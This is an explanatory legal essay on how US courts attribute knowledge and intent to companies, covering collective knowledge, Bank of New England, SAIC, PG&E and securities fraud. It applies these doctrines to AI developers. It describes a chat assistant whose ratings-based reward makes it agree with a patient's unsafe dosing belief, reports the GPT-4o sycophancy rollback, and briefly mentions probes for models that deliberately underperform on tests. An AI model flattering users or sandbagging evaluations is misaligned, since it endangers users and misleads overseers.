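# Attributing knowledge and intent when understanding is spread across AI models and teams

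## How law assigns knowledge and intent to a company

A company has no mind of its own, yet many legal rules depend on what it knew or intended. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that such rules require *scienter*. Courts find a company's scienter by attribution, which means treating the knowledge, intent and acts of certain people as the company's own. This is easy when one manager knew everything, but much harder when several people each knew a part, as is common in companies that build AI models.

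Suppose a company sells a chat assistant. Its training team shaped the model with a reward, a score that steers what the model learns, and based part of that score on users' ratings. The team knows that this reward favours a model that tends to agree with whatever the user already believes. The company's evaluators, who test the model before release, know that it goes along with a false belief about medicines in about one test conversation in twenty. The release team has just signed a contract with a chain of clinics and told them that the assistant is fit for patients, so it knows who will use the model. Nobody knows all three facts. A patient asks whether it is fine to double a dose, the model agrees, and the patient ends up in hospital.

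Whether the company knew it was exposing patients to a dangerous product, and whether it deceived the clinics, depends on which state of mind the claim requires and on whether a court may combine what three teams knew.

### The states of mind

Many American criminal statutes use four terms from the Model Penal Code: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the Code as a template for legislatures. Its drafters wanted to replace older words such as "maliciously", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, had no fixed meaning. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the lead opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court ranked the four terms in that order, from most to least blameworthy.

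A person acts with purpose when he wants the result, as in the opinion's example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) quotes the same opinion's definition of acting with knowledge, which is being "aware that a result is practically certain to follow". The person need not want that result. The opinion's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps driving, although he would have preferred a clear road.

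Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards. A driver is reckless if he sees a red light but speeds through because he is late, hoping the crossing is empty. A driver who is daydreaming and doesn't notice the light is negligent, because he should have seen the risk. This distinction is awkward to apply to companies because only recklessness requires that somebody was aware of the danger.

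Two further ideas let a court treat people as knowing things they did not actually know. One is constructive knowledge, which covers what a reasonably diligent person would have found out. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished it from actual knowledge in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel, which emailed him notices about how it had invested his retirement money and kept the details on a website he often visited. He testified that he did not remember reading them. The statute's deadline for suing ran from the day he had "actual knowledge", and the justices held unanimously that receiving a document is not the same as being aware of its contents. Intel would have had a much stronger argument if the deadline had depended on constructive knowledge.

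The other is wilful blindness. Suppose a traveller agrees to carry a locked suitcase through customs for money. He is almost sure it holds drugs, and he refuses the key so that he can deny knowing. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a court may treat him much as if he knew, because he believed it was highly probable that the suitcase held drugs and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

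Different claims require different states of mind because losing them has different consequences. A criminal conviction condemns the defendant, so legislatures usually require a blameworthy choice, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. In *Borden*, the Court held that a merely reckless assault could not count towards a 15-year minimum sentence. An ordinary civil suit mostly moves a loss from one party to another, so carelessness is often enough for liability, and in a contract claim even an honest mistake may be no defence.

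Civil fraud falls somewhere in between, as a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) shows. SAIC advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while working for firms with a stake in such recycling. A jury found that SAIC had broken its contract and violated the False Claims Act, the federal statute against defrauding the government. The fraud verdict cost SAIC about $2 million in damages, which the statute tripled, plus $577,500 in penalties. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the contract verdict stand but threw out the fraud judgment because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury on how a company comes to know something. Congress had limited the statute to people with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, and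 the judges did not want negligence to be enough to turn a breach of contract into fraud.

Regulators want somebody to file the report or inspect the pipe, and many of their rules require no state of mind for a basic breach. Some statutes punish "wilful" violations, and *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) cites a line of cases in which judges accepted something less than a wish to break the law, such as reckless disregard of a duty or plain indifference to it.

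In the clinic example, the patient may not need to prove that anyone knew anything. A careful company would have asked its evaluators about medicines before selling to clinics, and a negligence claim can rest on the failure to ask. Fraud would be harder for the clinics to prove, because they must show that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that its assurance was false.

### From an employee's mind to the company's

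American courts usually attribute states of mind to a company through *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is responsible for an employee's actions and state of mind if the employee, however junior, was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court brought the rule into federal criminal law in *New York Central* (1909), where it saw "every reason in public policy" to punish a corporation for its agents' knowledge and intent. Some other common-law courts have been stricter. They look to the state of mind of the people who direct the company, an approach that *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes as the identification doctrine.

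If a single release manager had read the training team's memo and the evaluators' results before assuring the clinics, courts could attribute the manager's knowledge to the company under respondeat superior. But *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) stresses that the rule requires prosecutors to find one employee who had all the knowledge needed for conviction.

Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends companies, give a simple example of the problem. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certification. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. Under respondeat superior alone, the company may have committed no crime.

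The gap also affects manslaughter cases. Diamantis's earlier article, *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), describes a ferry that set sail with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 passengers. The company that ran it was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the court found it not guilty because no individual had been sloppy enough to meet the required standard of gross negligence. Drawing on cases like this, *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) argues that respondeat superior does more harm through the cases it misses than through those it catches. People readily blame an organisation when many small failures combine to cause harm, but the rule requires a court to find an individual who committed the offence.

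### Adding up knowledge

On the collective-knowledge view, a company knows everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows all of it. The main argument for this view is that a company should not benefit from dividing facts among its staff. A federal appeals court adopted the view in the 1987 Bank of New England prosecution, partly because large firms compartmentalize their work.

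On the individual-scienter view, a company has a guilty state of mind only if at least one identifiable person connected with the act had it. The main argument for this view is that courts should not find a company guilty by combining the states of mind of innocent people. If one honest employee's message fails to reach another, supporters see a failure of communication, and they argue that treating it as knowledge would punish the company for lying when no employee lied.

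Writers disagree about how widely courts accept the collective view. Connor Elliott, a law student at the University of Chicago, writes in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that most federal appeals courts have adopted it but seldom apply it. Diamantis writes that most of them simply apply respondeat superior. Nyquist and colleagues find the doctrine only sporadically in the cases. They have an interest in it being weak, but they examine the cases decision by decision, and their reading seems the safest of the three.

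The SAIC case shows most fully what can go wrong when a court adds together what different employees know. The trial judge had told the jury to treat everything that employees knew as "one collective pool of information" and to ask whether the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the fraud. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that this instruction let a jury find knowing fraud even if it believed that no single person at SAIC was aware, or recklessly unaware, of both the nuclear contract and the conflicting business, and that the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges considered this a loose kind of constructive knowledge that went beyond what Congress had chosen to punish.

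The court did not think its ruling rewarded companies for keeping staff uninformed. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff may use that structure to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The court also sent the fraud claims against SAIC back rather than dismissing them, because some employees had known about both the contract and the conflicting work. The two views therefore differ less in practice than they first appear to. The difference matters most when the facts were scattered across the company, but nobody had arranged this on purpose or been reckless about putting them together.

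That is roughly the clinic example, and an analogy from Diamantis helps explain it. Suppose someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars. You have all the information, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. The chat company is in the same position before anyone puts the three teams' findings together. None of that information counts as knowledge under respondeat superior, while all of it might under the broad collective view.

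The second error can have serious consequences. Elliott imagines a tax preparation firm where one employee innocently files a false return while a colleague who knew of the error is out sick. On the broad view, the firm has knowingly filed a false return. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes a federal court that thought imputing everything each employee knows "would likely paralyze a corporation".

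Diamantis's solution is a sliding test with two factors: how hard it would have been for the company to bring the information together, and how its peers would have done with the same information. The chat company would do badly on the first factor, since one meeting would have been enough. But this test measures how well a company handles information, which sounds a lot like a test for negligence. That is a real objection if a legislature has reserved a penalty for those who knew, and Diamantis has to reply that knowledge in a large organisation never meant much more than how well it handles information.

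### Adding up intent

Courts have been far more reluctant to combine employees' intent than their knowledge. One Pennsylvania judge, quoted by Nyquist and colleagues, accepted collective knowledge but wrote in the same footnote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". The D.C. Circuit had earlier held, in a case against Air France, that several employees' negligent acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent.

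Apart from caution, another reason to treat knowledge and intent differently is that facts can be combined in a way that intentions cannot. If one file holds the rate of a fault and another holds the list of customers, anyone who reads both learns something that neither file contains, and a company could have had somebody read both. An intention is an aim that somebody has, so if three people each lack the aim of deceiving the clinics, the three together lack it too. If its teams' knowledge is added up, the chat company "knew" that its assurance to the clinics was false. It does not follow that the company meant to mislead them, since the training team was chasing good ratings and the release team believed what it wrote.

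Nyquist and colleagues argue that inferring intent from the combined knowledge would also make companies easier to find guilty than individuals. A person who holds all the facts has at least had the chance to see what they mean and stop, which the company in the example never had.

A prosecutor may still have other ways to prove a company's intent. A written policy can be evidence of an aim that the organisation adopted as its own, and so can a decision to keep two teams apart so that neither learns too much. Judges have also been more willing to consider the staff as a whole in the regulatory cases, where the company had a clear duty and "wilful" could mean indifference. Even in those cases, the facts suggested that the company had deliberately disregarded its duty.

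Prosecutors are currently less inclined to test these limits. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, described new guidelines for foreign-bribery cases. According to *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, they direct prosecutors to focus on the misconduct of individuals "rather than collective knowledge theories". That December Galeotti and the deputy attorney general extended this approach to corporate prosecutions generally, while leaving room for exceptions. The policy concerns which cases prosecutors bring, so it does not bind judges or private plaintiffs, and a later administration can drop it.

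### Where the facts sit in an AI company

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, is a real example of knowledge scattered within a company. OpenAI soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they worried more about tone than flattery. The standard tests looked good, and no pre-release test tracked sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the company launched because of positive signals from users who had tried the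 model. The company therefore had the testers' unease on record, but only as a vague impression, and no test result tied it to the reward.

A court that wanted to reconstruct what such a company knew would have to look in several places, which different people can read.

| Where the facts sit | What they may show | Who can normally read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | What the model learned from, and which behaviour earned a high score | The training team; outsiders hardly ever |
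| Test results | How often a behaviour appears under test conditions | Internal evaluators, and whoever receives their reports |
| Classifier flags (automatic marks that monitoring software puts on risky conversations or actions) | That a particular use looked dangerous | The software first; safety staff for the cases that reach them |
| Incident reports | What went wrong after release | Support, security and legal staff; regulators where a law requires a report |
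| Outside evaluators' findings | What independent testers saw with the access they had | The evaluators and their contacts at the company; the public if the company publishes or permits it |
| Chain of thought (the text a model writes as working before it answers) | The model's apparent reasons in a single case | The developer's staff and monitoring software; users often see only a summary or nothing |
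| Model internals (learned weights, and the activations computed while the model runs) | Possibly what the model represents, if someone can decode it | Staff with access to the weights, and only with interpretability tools |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data, chain of thought, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company had trained and deployed its model. It noted some exceptions, including chain-of-thought access in a few cases, but access generally depended on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out graded levels of access. The highest level would go beyond current practice by giving outsiders the model's full activations and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Evaluators can use activations to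 run probes, which are simple detectors that may help catch a model deliberately underperforming on a test.

Respondeat superior fits some rows of the table better than others. Test results raise no new problem, because one person wrote them and another read them or should have. An outside evaluator is usually not an employee, so its findings most clearly become the company's knowledge when someone at the company opens the report. Training data is a more unusual case. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating a developer as knowing the risks that its training data reflects, on the ground that training on a body of text is a form of research. A large model may be trained on far more text than any staff could read, so this would be a very broad form of constructive knowledge.

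Flags and chains of thought that no employee has opened closely resemble Sulyma's retirement notices. The company has them and could read them, but under an actual-knowledge standard that may not be enough. Model internals are further from actual knowledge, because Sulyma could have understood the notices by reading them, whereas an engineer who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers. Whether those numbers contain anything a court should call a fact depends on how well someone can interpret them.

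## Bank of New England: adding up what employees know

The leading American decision on collective knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), in which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Lawyers usually cite the case for the idea that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. The facts fit that idea less well than the case's reputation suggests, because some people at the bank seem to have known everything that mattered.

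### The withdrawals

Federal rules required banks to file a report within fifteen days whenever a customer deposited or withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. A bank that wilfully failed to report committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

James McDonough had been a customer at the bank's Prudential branch since 1978 and withdrew large sums from corporate accounts several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he asked for counter cheques, which are blank cheques that a teller encodes with the customer's account number. Each time, he made two to four cheques payable to cash, every one for less than $10,000, and presented them together to a single teller. The teller recorded the cheques separately and handed him one lump sum, which always came to more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals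 until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Every teller who served McDonough on those 31 occasions saw the whole withdrawal. Some retellings get this wrong. Connor Elliott's essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, for example, describes him as spreading his business across different tellers so that none of them saw the total, which would make the case a perfect example of scattered knowledge.

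The bank first argued that it had nothing to report because no single cheque reached $10,000. The judges readily rejected this because the regulations defined a transaction as the physical transfer of currency from one person to another, and each visit involved one transfer. The bank had therefore broken the rule 31 times. To convict it of a crime, the jury also had to find that the bank knew of the reporting requirement and specifically intended to break the law.

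Prosecutors had charged the bank, McDonough, and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The trial judge directed an acquittal for all four on a conspiracy charge. The jury convicted the bank on other charges, but McDonough and the head tellers were cleared of everything.

### What the court added together

To know that it was breaking the rule, the bank had to know that it had paid out more than $10,000 in cash and that the reporting duty applied even when the customer used several smaller cheques. The teller always knew how much cash had been paid out, and the trial judge's instructions were about the duty.

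She began with ordinary respondeat superior. If any employee had learned on the job that multiple cheques required a report, the bank knew it. Then she told the jurors to look at the bank as an institution, and said that "its knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. Under this instruction, if one clerk knew that banks must report cash withdrawals over $10,000 and another knew that several cheques cashed together make one withdrawal, the bank knew both. Together with what the teller saw, this meant the bank knew that it had to file a report.

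The bank objected that the instruction let jurors convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company with a compartmentalized structure, and it stated the principle more broadly than the trial judge had. It said that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what its employees know about the parts, even if those handling one part don't know what the others are doing. This principle covers knowledge of events as well as law, so it would apply even if no teller saw the total. The court did not need such a broad principle to uphold this conviction.

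They drew mainly on cases about trucking firms. In a 1974 case, as Nyquist and colleagues describe it, a trucking company's employees collectively knew that the company was violating safety rules, and the company declined to act on what they knew. Those firms had specific duties to keep logs or to keep unfit drivers off the road, much as the bank had a specific duty to report.

### How the jury could find wilfulness

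To convict the bank, jurors had to find that it had acted wilfully as well as knowingly. The trial judge defined acting wilfully as acting with a specific intent to disobey the law. Jurors could find that the bank had done so if one employee, in the course of the job, wilfully failed to do what was needed to file the reports, or if the bank as an organisation had consciously avoided learning about the reporting rules and observing them. For the second route, the prosecution had to prove "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge told jurors to consider whether the bank had tried to teach its staff the law, checked on them and carried out its own policies, and how it had responded to warnings in 1984 and 1985.

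Jurors using the organisational theory judged how the bank as a whole had behaved towards its duty. They did not combine the innocent aims of several employees into a guilty one, though the theory is easy to mistake for adding up intent in this way. The appeals court accepted the theory because the Supreme Court had already approved defining wilfulness under federal regulatory statutes as disregard for the statute and indifference to its requirements.

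There was plenty of evidence for both theories. In May 1983, when the charged period began, the bank sent all branch managers and head tellers a memo instructing them to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual contained a similar instruction, and a bank auditor had discussed the point with Orlandella and Murphy. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that McDonough's transactions were reportable. She also testified that Murphy once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees found the withdrawals unusual, guessed that he was a bookmaker and suspected that he was arranging his transactions to avoid the reports. The judges held that, given those suspicions, the jury could treat the failure even to inquire as flagrant indifference.

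On 7 August 1984, after the withdrawals had ended, the bank learned that law-enforcement agencies were investigating McDonough, and the branch manager and head teller learned that his transactions were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report his 31 July withdrawal on time but didn't do so, and the trial judge let the jury consider this failure as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind.

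Jurors could convict on either theory, so we can't tell from the verdict which one they used. They acquitted both head tellers, which makes it more likely that they relied on the bank's indifference as an organisation. But this is only a guess, because the head tellers were charged with aiding and abetting, and the jurors may have had some other employee in mind.

### The deflationary reading

In 1997 Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* that the case established much less than people thought. They called the broadest reading of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story", as Elliott reports. They pointed out that the tellers may well have known they were breaking the law. In their view, this case and the earlier ones implicitly required wilful blindness by the company before a court could give a collective-knowledge instruction. They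 warned that without some such limit, the rule "could in fact punish a company for its negligence" (quoted in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*).

The record supports them. If the jury believed Wong, Murphy knew about the transactions and the duty to file, and on at least one occasion chose not to file. For that occasion, respondeat superior would have been enough, without adding up what different employees knew. Nyquist and colleagues likewise conclude that the finding of wilfulness seems to rest on the head teller. That slightly oversimplifies the finding, because the judges also relied on other employees' suspicions and their failure to ask.

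Elliott replies that unshared knowledge differs from avoided knowledge. In a true collective-knowledge case, the employees already have the information, but nobody has put it together. If courts treat the company as a single mind, the wilful-blindness reading is contradictory, because the company would have to know exactly what it was doing wrong while avoiding that knowledge.

Elliott concedes that this can look like a pointless theoretical question, but he sees a practical consequence. If one manager deliberately avoided learning the facts, a court can find wilful blindness in the usual way. If only the firm's structure kept the facts apart, a judge who insists on wilful blindness must either infer it from loose evidence about corporate culture or let the company off.

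The reply works as a criticism of the general theory, but it is less effective against Hagemann and Grinstein's account of this bank. There is no contradiction if the blindness is attributed to individual employees rather than to the company. Employees who suspected that McDonough was dodging the reports and did not ask whether they should file one were avoiding knowledge in the ordinary sense.

Elliott would prefer courts to ask whether a company had built a system that could take in the information the law required it to act on. He thinks the bank fails this test because its routine responded only to single transactions above $10,000. But the memo and the manual told staff to combine transactions, so the bank's written rules were adequate. Staff did not follow them, which again suggests that individuals knew.

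### Science Applications International

The sharpest judicial criticism of the doctrine comes from the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the case of the nuclear adviser with undisclosed conflicts of interest. The government relied mainly on *Bank of New England* to defend the instruction about a "collective pool" of information. The judges called that case "easily distinguishable" for two reasons.

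One reason was that the bank's guilty intent had depended on specific employees, whereas the SAIC instruction let jurors find fraud without any guilty employee. This overstates the role of specific employees in the Boston trial, where jurors could also convict for organisational indifference. The judges gave more weight to their other reason. The First Circuit had worried about companies that divide up what their employees know, but Congress had already dealt with that problem in 1986, when it extended the False Claims Act to deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A Senate committee said at the time that it had in mind the "ostrich-like" conduct of officers who insulate themselves from their subordinates' false claims. Pooling employees' knowledge could therefore extend liability only to companies that had been neither deliberately ignorant nor reckless.

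The sums at stake help explain the court's caution. The jury had awarded only $78 for SAIC's breach of contract, so almost all of the judgment came from the fraud verdict.

The two trials also differed in what the government had to prove beyond knowledge. In Boston, it had to prove wilfulness separately, so the bank still had a defence if its employees had merely failed to communicate. The False Claims Act requires no specific intent, so once the pooled information counted as knowledge, the government had proved the whole guilty state of mind. The only remaining protection was a general instruction that negligence was not enough, and the D.C. Circuit feared that jurors would find this confusing.

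Massachusetts courts apply nearly the opposite rule. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 2011 decision there that allows collective knowledge when a crime requires "a showing of knowledge only" and forbids it when the crime requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 a Massachusetts appeals court used the doctrine to find probable cause that a company had knowingly violated a labour-trafficking statute. Massachusetts therefore permits adding up employees' knowledge in the kind of case where doing so can most affect the outcome, and where the D.C. Circuit considered it most dangerous. The conflict is not quite direct, because the D.C. Circuit was interpreting a federal civil statute with its own definition of knowledge.

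### The Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline

On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured and caught fire in San Bruno, California. Eight people died and 58 were injured, according to Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*. PG&E's records listed the pipe as seamless, but Courthouse News reported that it had a long welded seam of a type engineers consider more prone to leaks and ruptures. Federal prosecutors charged the company with knowingly and wilfully violating pipeline safety rules on keeping records and assessing threats.

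The court had to rule on collective knowledge twice, first about the grand jury that indicted PG&E and then about the trial jury. The prosecutor had told the grand jurors that the company could act wilfully through the actions of all its employees, rather than through any one of them. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the indictment, and its lawyer argued that collective knowledge cannot show specific intent, according to Courthouse News.

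In December 2015 the court refused. It found ample precedent for using collective knowledge to prove that a company acted "knowingly". It was more careful about wilfulness, as Nyquist and colleagues explain. The court said the prosecutor had not asked the grand jurors to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". The jurors could consider whether employees who knew of a duty and disregarded it had together shown that the company violated the duty wilfully. The court also applied a very deferential standard, under which it would dismiss only for errors that had prejudiced PG&E.

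At trial, the rule on intent was stricter. Solow reports that jurors could still find knowledge from what the employees knew collectively. However, the final instruction of July 2016 allowed them to find wilfulness only if a particular employee had acted wilfully.

After a trial of more than five weeks, the jury convicted PG&E on five of eleven pipeline counts and of obstructing the accident investigation. The obstruction charge concerned a letter in which PG&E told investigators that one of its policies was an unapproved draft, although it had been operating under that policy since 2009. According to the Department of Justice's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, the court sentenced PG&E to five years of probation and fined it.

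The verdict was less radical than early commentary suggested, because the judge told the jurors that they had to find one person who had acted wilfully. Solow, a defence lawyer who once led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, called it the first contested case in decades to convict a company on a theory of collective intent, and wrote that the jury could find wilfulness from the company's legal duty. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) likewise reported that the government had won without establishing any particular employee's guilty mind. Prosecutors may never have singled out one person at the trial, but Nyquist and colleagues' account of what the jury had to find is more reliable because it cites the wilfulness instruction itself.

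The prosecutors also did not describe the case as a sum of innocent mistakes. The Department of Justice's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations* quotes the US Attorney, Brian Stretch, who praised PG&E's field workers after the verdict and blamed "the choices and priorities set at the top".

### Where the doctrine stands in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has moved further from collective knowledge than the courts have. In a May 2025 memo (summarised in Holland & Knight, 2025), it made prosecuting individual criminals its "first priority" and accepted that some corporate misconduct does not warrant prosecuting the company. At a conference in December 2025, its officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct they can fairly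 attribute to it. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), Galeotti added that it may be improper to extract a settlement by threatening a trial against the company alone.

The remark about settlements may matter most, because a company that settles never finds out whether a judge would have accepted the theory against it. A weak doctrine can therefore still be useful in negotiation. Nyquist and colleagues expect the policy to have some effect on settlements but little in court, where the doctrine was already narrow. They also warn companies not to relax, because the time limit for bringing charges can run longer than an administration and state prosecutors need not follow federal policy.

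In rough terms, a judge may let a criminal jury add up what employees knew, at least where the company had a specific regulatory duty. To find intent, courts usually want a culpable person or something close to deliberate disregard. The culpable person need not be the one who acted. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled that an accounting firm could not escape a charge over a false tax return just because the employee who signed it was innocent. The judges observed that otherwise any tax preparer could avoid prosecution by having an innocent employee sign.

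Solow finds an older obstacle to collective knowledge in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 defamation decision. The newspaper had stories in its files that contradicted an advertisement it printed. The Court held that this did not establish that the newspaper "knew" the advertisement was false, because the required state of mind had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. Solow treats this as a rejection of adding up what different employees know. The decision better supports the narrower point that the Court later made about Sulyma's retirement notices, and it concerned defamation's special "actual malice" standard.

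### If nobody had reason to ask

*Bank of New England* would have been a much purer test of adding up what employees know if each employee had known only something harmless. Suppose a customer withdraws $5,500 in cash at each of two branches on the same day. Neither teller knows about the other withdrawal or has any reason to think the one they handled is unusual. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash withdrawals totalling more than $10,000 in a day, but has never heard of this customer.

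Mihailis Diamantis uses a version of this example in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* to show that adding up what employees know, taken literally, achieves very little. The bank would know about both withdrawals and the rule, but it would not know that it owed a report until someone recognised that both tellers had served the same customer and added the amounts. A court that says the bank knew it had to report is therefore attributing to the bank an inference that nobody made. Diamantis worries that the doctrine has no stopping point, because infinitely many inferences follow from any set of facts.

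The First Circuit had considered a similar case in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985). In one day a customer bought three cheques of about $8,500 each from three tellers at two branches of a bank, and he bought nine more on other days. The court held that the bank had committed no crime by failing to report these purchases, because it did not know that he had structured them. One judge thought that the bank should have reported the three purchases made on a single day, and in 1987 the court described that narrower question as still open. But in 1985 it did not pool the tellers' knowledge to convict. The Treasury has since told banks to combine a customer's transactions over a business day if the bank "has knowledge" that they are for the same person and total more than $10,000. Under that wording, a bank's duty to report can depend on whether its tellers' separate knowledge is combined and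 attributed to the bank.

Under the instructions in *Bank of New England*, a jury might find that the two-branch bank had the necessary knowledge, but it should still acquit. No employee wilfully failed to file, and it is hard to call an organisation flagrantly indifferent when nobody in it had reason to ask. The final instruction in the PG&E trial would lead to the same result, and under the D.C. Circuit's approach the case would fail earlier, on the knowledge element. The bank would face a real risk of conviction only if the offence required knowledge alone and the court followed a rule like the one in Massachusetts. Under Diamantis's test, much would depend on whether software that matches withdrawals by customer was cheap and whether other banks used it.

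The company that sold its chat assistant to clinics is in a worse position than this bank, because its release team had an obvious reason to ask the evaluators what they had found. It is in a better position than the real Bank of New England, because none of its employees had suspicions like those of the staff at the Prudential branch. And unless a statute required the company to test for this danger or report it, prosecutors would have no specific duty to point to like the one that made the Bank of New England's indifference a crime.

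## US securities fraud: whose mind must hold the intent

The Bank of New England got into trouble for failing to report when it had a duty to. Securities fraud usually starts with something a company told investors, such as a sentence in an annual report that several people drafted, checked and signed. If the sentence is false, some of those people may have known, and employees in another department may have known the truth without ever seeing the sentence. US appeals courts disagree about which of these people's states of mind count as the company's.

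### What investors must prove

Most private lawsuits for securities fraud rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under a 1934 statute. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make the rest of a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling a security. Judge Garwood (2004), in *Southland Securities Corporation v. Inspire Insurance Solutions Inc*, lists five elements of a claim: (1) a misstatement or omission (2) of a material fact, (3) made with scienter, (4) on which the investors relied, and (5) which caused their loss.

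Courts presume that a public falsehood affected the market price, so investors who never read the annual report can still establish reliance and sue. The presumption also lets them sue together as a class.

Scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, is much harder to prove. The federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, but only when the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. Even inexcusable negligence isn't enough. If the statement was a prediction, investors must show that the speaker actually knew it was false.

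Investors also have to make much of this case without the company's internal documents, which they cannot demand until a judge has ruled on whether to dismiss it. Under a 1995 statute, their complaint must set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Emily Erickson's *Structural Scienter* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2024) cites a count of 6,550 securities class actions since 1996. Only nine had gone to a verdict, and most of the rest had ended in dismissal or settlement. So when judges discuss a company's state of mind, they are nearly always deciding whether the investors' allegations are convincing enough for the case to continue.

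### The people behind the statement

INSpire Insurance Solutions sold software to insurers and administered their policies and claims. Its investors alleged that officers had praised the software despite critical flaws and had issued misleading revenue and earnings figures. In early November 1998, four of the officers sold shares at $30 to $31. On 11 December, the company cut its earnings forecast, and the share price fell from about $31 to under $18.

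The investors relied partly on "group pleading", a doctrine that lets a court presume that a company's senior officers jointly wrote its reports and press releases. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the doctrine because a job title does not show who wrote a sentence or what that person knew. To decide whether the company itself had scienter, the court looked at the officials who made or issued the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. It refused to look "generally to the collective knowledge" of all the company's employees.

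Garwood took the reasoning from the ordinary law of fraud, which requires that somebody involved in the false statement actually had the guilty state of mind. The Fifth Circuit's rule therefore favours the company in a case like the conflict-of-interest example, where one employee makes the false statement and another knows the truth.

In *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, Judge Posner (2008) adopted this rule for the Seventh Circuit and applied it to hypothetical cases. In one, a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings, and the chief executive repeats the figure in good faith. The company lacks scienter, even if the chief executive was careless. In another, an employee embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the theft, knowing that the company will overstate its assets as a result. The company has not committed fraud, because the employee was not acting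 on its behalf.

Posner then imagined an employee who knowingly passes false information to superiors in order to help the company. He thought the Fifth Circuit's rule implied that the company would be liable, even though everyone who spoke in public was innocent. On that reading, the rule covers more than the person who signs the report. The court did not decide the point because the Tellabs investors had not argued it.

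### Inferring that somebody knew

The dispute in *Makor* concerned Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks. More than half of its sales came from a switching system called the TITAN 5500. In December 2000 the company announced that the successor, the 6500, was "available now" and that sales of the 5500 would keep growing. According to the complaint, the market for the 5500 was already collapsing. Tellabs's largest customer halved its orders the next month, and Tellabs sent customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of systems they had not ordered, then rented extra storage for the returns. It shipped no 6500s in the roughly six months that the complaint covered. The share price fell from a peak of $67 to just under $16.

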